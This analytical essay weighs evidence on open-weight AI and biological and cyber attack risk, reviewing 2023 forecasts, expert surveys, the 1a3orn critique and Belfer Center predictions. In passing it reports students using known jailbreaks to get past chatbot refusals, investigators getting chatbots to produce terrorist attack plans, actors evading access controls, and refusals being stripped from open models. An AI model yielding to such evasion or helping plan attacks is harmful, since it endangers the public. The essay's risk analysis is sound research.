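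The article appeared in a venture capital firm's newsletter and reports GreyNoise's findings secondhand. If the account is accurate, the campaign is the kind of documented incident that was missing in 2024. Although it is hard to call the campaign fine for the schools, it fits Lambert's forecast of acceleration, since criminals already exploited newly disclosed flaws without AI.

### Do open models help defenders more?

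Supporters of open release argue that defenders need the same tools as attackers. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) accepts that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that banning open models would leave defenders without models of comparable ability. For example, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a system that stops one such attack can fend off millions more.

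Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, told The Next Web that this was overstated. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot replace its computer systems that fast. UK AISI says open models' lag gives defenders a few months to prepare with the best closed models before attackers can download something similar. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) warned that this period was getting shorter.

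Anthropic did not sign the letter. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, it supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. That position is narrower than it sounds, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

The argument about defenders is much stronger for hacking than for biology. A company that uses an open model to find a flaw in its software can often fix it within days and send the fix to every user. Vaccines and treatments for a new virus take far longer to develop and distribute. Even if Lambert is right about hacking, his evidence would not show that an open-weight model above a biological threshold was safe to publish.

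## What became of the 2023 predictions of AI-aided biological attacks

In July 2023, Dario Amodei warned the US Senate that AI systems might be able to fill every gap in a biological attacker's knowledge within two to three years. By the end of that period, in July 2026, Anthropic had concluded that one of its closed models met the company's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. No official tester had reported anything similar about an open-weight model. In October 2026, researchers at Harvard still described the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a future event.

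### Four warnings from 2023

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) contains the most specific forecast. An Anthropic blog post, which 1a3orn quotes in *Propaganda or Science*, made a similar forecast but compared the models with the internet. A month before Amodei testified, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) had given a warning based on a classroom exercise at MIT. In November, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety.

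| Warning | What might happen | By when | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | a "substantial risk" that AI could "fill in all the missing pieces" | July 2025 to July 2026 | no "appropriate guardrails and mitigations" |
| Anthropic's blog post | models speed up an attacker compared with the internet alone, and make new tasks possible | two to three years, "rather than five or more" | the models are "unmitigated" |
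| Soice and colleagues | people with little or no laboratory training gain access to viruses that could cause a pandemic | no date | someone credibly identifies such viruses |
| Bletchley Declaration | serious or even catastrophic harm, with particular concern about biotechnology and cyber security | no date | none stated |

Amodei based his forecast on a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. They asked whether models could supply specialist knowledge that an attacker can't find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably".

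Amodei then extrapolated from the pace of AI progress. He told the senators that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that the efficiency of algorithms roughly doubled each year. Multiplying these rates gives yearly growth of between

2 × √2 × 2 ≈ 5.7 and 5 × 2 × 2 = 20

times, or somewhere between 32 and 8,000 times over two to three years. Even if those figures were right, Amodei gave no public evidence of how much they would improve a model's biology. He deliberately kept his account of the biological findings vague and offered senators private briefings.

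The condition about guardrails soon dropped out of the forecast. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, Amodei's spoken statement went straight from "all the missing pieces" to "enabling many more actors" to carry out attacks. The IBJ's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, a business newspaper's report of the hearing, presented the forecast as a fear of AI-made bioweapons "in as little as two years", only the near end of his range.

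### An hour in a classroom

Soice and colleagues gave three groups of three or four people with no relevant technical background an hour to find out from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer and could choose from chatbots ranging from GPT-4 to open models such as FreedomGPT. The chatbots named four dangerous viruses and described in general terms how laboratories obtain them. One group met no refusals, and the other two used known jailbreaks to get past the refusals they met.

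The exercise had no comparison group limited to a search engine, and the students could also search the web on their own devices. Soice and colleagues relied on what each group reported at the end rather than on detailed records, and they acknowledge that the exercise was not a rigorous experiment. They don't say which chatbot gave which answer, so it's impossible to tell from the exercise whether the open models contributed anything.

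They also accepted that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. But they said the main reason was that little is publicly known about which viruses could start one. Their forecast is hard to test because it has no date and applies only after someone has identified such a virus.

### Did models become able to help?

Anthropic's blog post set the lower threshold, which Claude Opus 4 had arguably met by May 2025 in the company's planning trial. This was slightly earlier than forecast, although the trial showed an advantage only in written plans.

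Amodei's forecast concerned a model that could fill in *all* the missing pieces, which is a higher bar than Anthropic's threshold of significant help. Claude Mythos 5 met that threshold for known weapons in the summer of 2026, just inside the forecast's window. But plans made with an earlier version still contained critical mistakes, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 had found no clear uplift.

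Outside experts were also more cautious. In August 2026, a month after the period covered by Amodei's prediction ended, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quoted Steph Guerra, the lead author of a RAND report on the subject. Guerra said that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

Amodei's forecast was right about the direction and roughly right about the timing, but it probably overstated how complete AI's help would be. It is also hard to prove wrong, because he spoke of a "substantial risk". If he meant a 30% chance, he could be well calibrated even if what he warned of never happened. The best evidence in his favour comes from his own company, which made the forecast and later judged that its model had crossed the threshold.

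Some experts still use the same two-to-three-year window. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a September survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would within two to three years. Because the figure combines both answers, it doesn't show how many thought AI had already increased the risk.

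### Did open models gain the same ability?

Amodei made a weaker claim about open models. He listed them as one of several routes for bad actors, who could repurpose them "if powerful enough open-source models become available", but he did not say when that would happen.

No published assessment shows that an open-weight model reached dangerous capability levels before 2025. The question remains open for the models of 2026 because official testers have concentrated on hacking. Forecasts about open models are difficult to score when so few people test the models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* describes how such gaps in testing can arise. After one developer had tested an open-weight model and judged it safe to release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

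### Did an attack follow?

None of the four warnings predicted an attack by a particular date. Amodei predicted that more people would have the technical ability to carry one out, which is a different claim because most people with that ability would never use it.

The closest cases on record are attempts to use closed models for risky research. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases since December 2025 in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens report that two involved laboratory research to make dangerous viruses more harmful, which some scientists do to study pandemics. Anthropic said intent was difficult to determine. It took the cases as evidence that state actors were evading its access controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

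Terrorists do use AI for other purposes. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich that they had begun using it years earlier (*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, 2026). Juelich also describes a test in which US Government Accountability Office investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks. Juelich's examples are bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, which need far less scientific skill than a biological weapon.

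Pazzanese (2026) wrote in October, in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that there was still time to act before "the first big AI-enabled tragedy strikes". This suggests that no large AI-aided biological attack was publicly known by then, but it doesn't rule out a failed or secret attempt.

### What forecasters expected

The lack of attacks since 2023 is weak evidence about whether the risk has risen, because even the pessimistic estimates are low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test, the VCT. Twenty-two superforecasters,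 people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave similar answers.

If the annual risk were 0.3%, the chance of three years without such an epidemic would be 0.997³, or 99.1%. If the risk were 1.5%, the chance would be 0.985³, or 95.6%. Someone who initially thought these two annual risks equally likely should, after three years without such an epidemic, put the probability of the lower one at only 51%.

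Most of the experts did not expect an AI model to match the best of five teams of virologists on the test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts also did not expect models to give strong answers to long questions about biological threats until the 2030s, but models could probably already do this too.

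Taken literally, the survey implies that the experts should then have raised their estimate fivefold. A later survey by the same institute suggests otherwise. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about the mid-2025 laboratory trial before its results were known. Although o3 had already passed the test, this group's median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But participants in the first survey may have assumed that a model with such a high score would be far more useful in practice.

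The laboratory trial produced the opposite surprise, with models helping less than expected. Virologists made the largest errors:

| Median forecast of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists mainly overestimated how well beginners would do in a laboratory, with or without the models. They expected the models to raise the success rate by only about a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

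After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what would change the participants' minds. The median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. The participants did not expect such a result soon, and predicted that 7% of novices would succeed with models in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

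In the first survey, the experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. They put it at 0.4% if governments also required the strongest models to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders. The survey summary doesn't separate the effect of closed weights from that of the other measures. Publishing the weights of a model this capable would remove the developer's protections, but DNA screening would still work.

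### 1a3orn follows the footnotes

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish. In November 2023, 1a3orn criticized the evidence for the warnings about biological attacks, after looking up every biological-risk citation in the paper.

1a3orn found that the paper's citations led mainly to Anthropic's statements, whose data nobody outside the company could see, and to the classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues. One of the other sources was an overview that cited the same exercise and described the risks as "still largely speculative". The number of footnotes made it look as if the paper drew on several independent findings.

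Some claims also grew stronger as others repeated them. *Propaganda or Science* quotes a Center for AI Safety survey of AI risks that cites the exercise to support the claim that systems like ChatGPT can give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly viruses. The students never tested this because, according to Soice and colleagues, they did not have time to ask a chatbot to take them through a procedure.

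1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best of the evidence, but still very thin. The company's experts had spent more than 150 hours questioning its models, but Anthropic did not say whether anyone had spent as long looking for the same information online. It published a comparison of this kind in 2025, with its planning trial. 1a3orn was right that the public evidence in 2023 was poor, but Anthropic's forecast about help with planning held up better than that evidence suggested it would.

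One commenter on the post pointed out that the policy paper explicitly declines, in a footnote, to claim that "existing models are already too risky". Another complained that defenders of open models kept rebutting a claim about current systems that nobody serious was making. A third disagreed, citing a researcher on the Llama 2 exercise who had apparently said that week that Llama 2's release had harmed everyone on Earth.

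1a3orn accepted that the post should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models. But 1a3orn also countered in *Propaganda or Science* that the paper's factual claims were about models that might be far in the future, while its policy proposals were for now or soon. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't make the proposals wrong. If nobody can recall published weights, a government has to prepare before a dangerous model exists.

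A commenter who worked at SecureBio said that researchers may have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, such as a realistic way for a beginner to obtain a virus. 1a3orn replied that an organisation asking for new laws based on secret evidence has to be "absolutely above reproach" in its public reasoning, and should pay trusted critics to work with it. Independent experts could examine such evidence in confidence, as METR did for OpenAI.

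Critics of the warnings also made predictions that failed. One commenter thought it quite possible that within two years governments would ban open models more capable than GPT-4 because of biological risk. Two years later, anyone could download several such models.

### Do terrorists want this technology?

Terrorism specialists have a different reason for doubt. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, argues that many of the threats people expected from AI remain hypothetical. Terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

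The usual historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and a lot of money. It released a nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people. The Combating Terrorism Center concludes that even a group with these resources failed to build a true weapon of mass destruction.

These arguments are good evidence that attacks of this kind will be rare. They are weaker evidence of how AI changes the odds. Terrorists' preference for simple tools is a reason to expect them to use downloadable models, which are cheap and easy to adapt, even if few will want to run a virology laboratory. Aum's failure can also support the warnings, because an AI model that catches mistakes might be most useful to a group that already has money, equipment and some training.

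### Did the safeguards prevent it?

Amodei's defenders can reply that the lack of an attack doesn't refute him, because he warned of what might happen without guardrails and the developers of the strongest closed models then added them.

That is a fair defence of the claim about attacks, but not of the claim about ability, because researchers can test a model with its safeguards switched off, as they did in Anthropic's planning trial and in the laboratory trial. If novices with an unrestricted model do no better than novices with the internet, safeguards cannot explain the result.

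The defence doesn't work for open-weight models either. Their refusals are so easy to remove that these models have met Amodei's condition all along. If Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek V3 had been able to supply all the missing pieces, the developer's safeguards would not have stopped a determined user. The models' limited ability, the difficulty of laboratory work and the small number of people who want to cause a pandemic explain the absence of an attack much better.

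A prediction of AI-aided biological attacks cannot be proved wrong if every year without an attack is credited to safeguards. A more useful forecast would name a test to be run without safeguards, a date, and a score that would count against the forecast.

### The Belfer Center's predictions

Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues made new forecasts in October 2026. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI may happen. The researchers wanted to help prevent such an attack or, failing that, to better inform the debate afterwards.

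Casper told Pazzanese that "major" meant more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Some laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds. This definition makes it much easier to agree on whether the event has happened than it was with the 2023 warnings.

Casper also said that the harm will probably come through biology, chemistry or hacking, and that the model will probably be either open-weight or closed but poorly safeguarded. The second prediction would be easier to test if people agreed in advance on what "poorly safeguarded" means. After a disaster, almost everyone will describe the model involved that way, so hardly any outcome could prove the prediction wrong.

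Both expectations concern how an attack would happen, and neither sets a date, so they can't be scored until an attack occurs. Even then, they may not settle the argument about biological attacks, because a terrorist group that used an open-weight model to cause a billion dollars of damage to computer systems would fulfil both.
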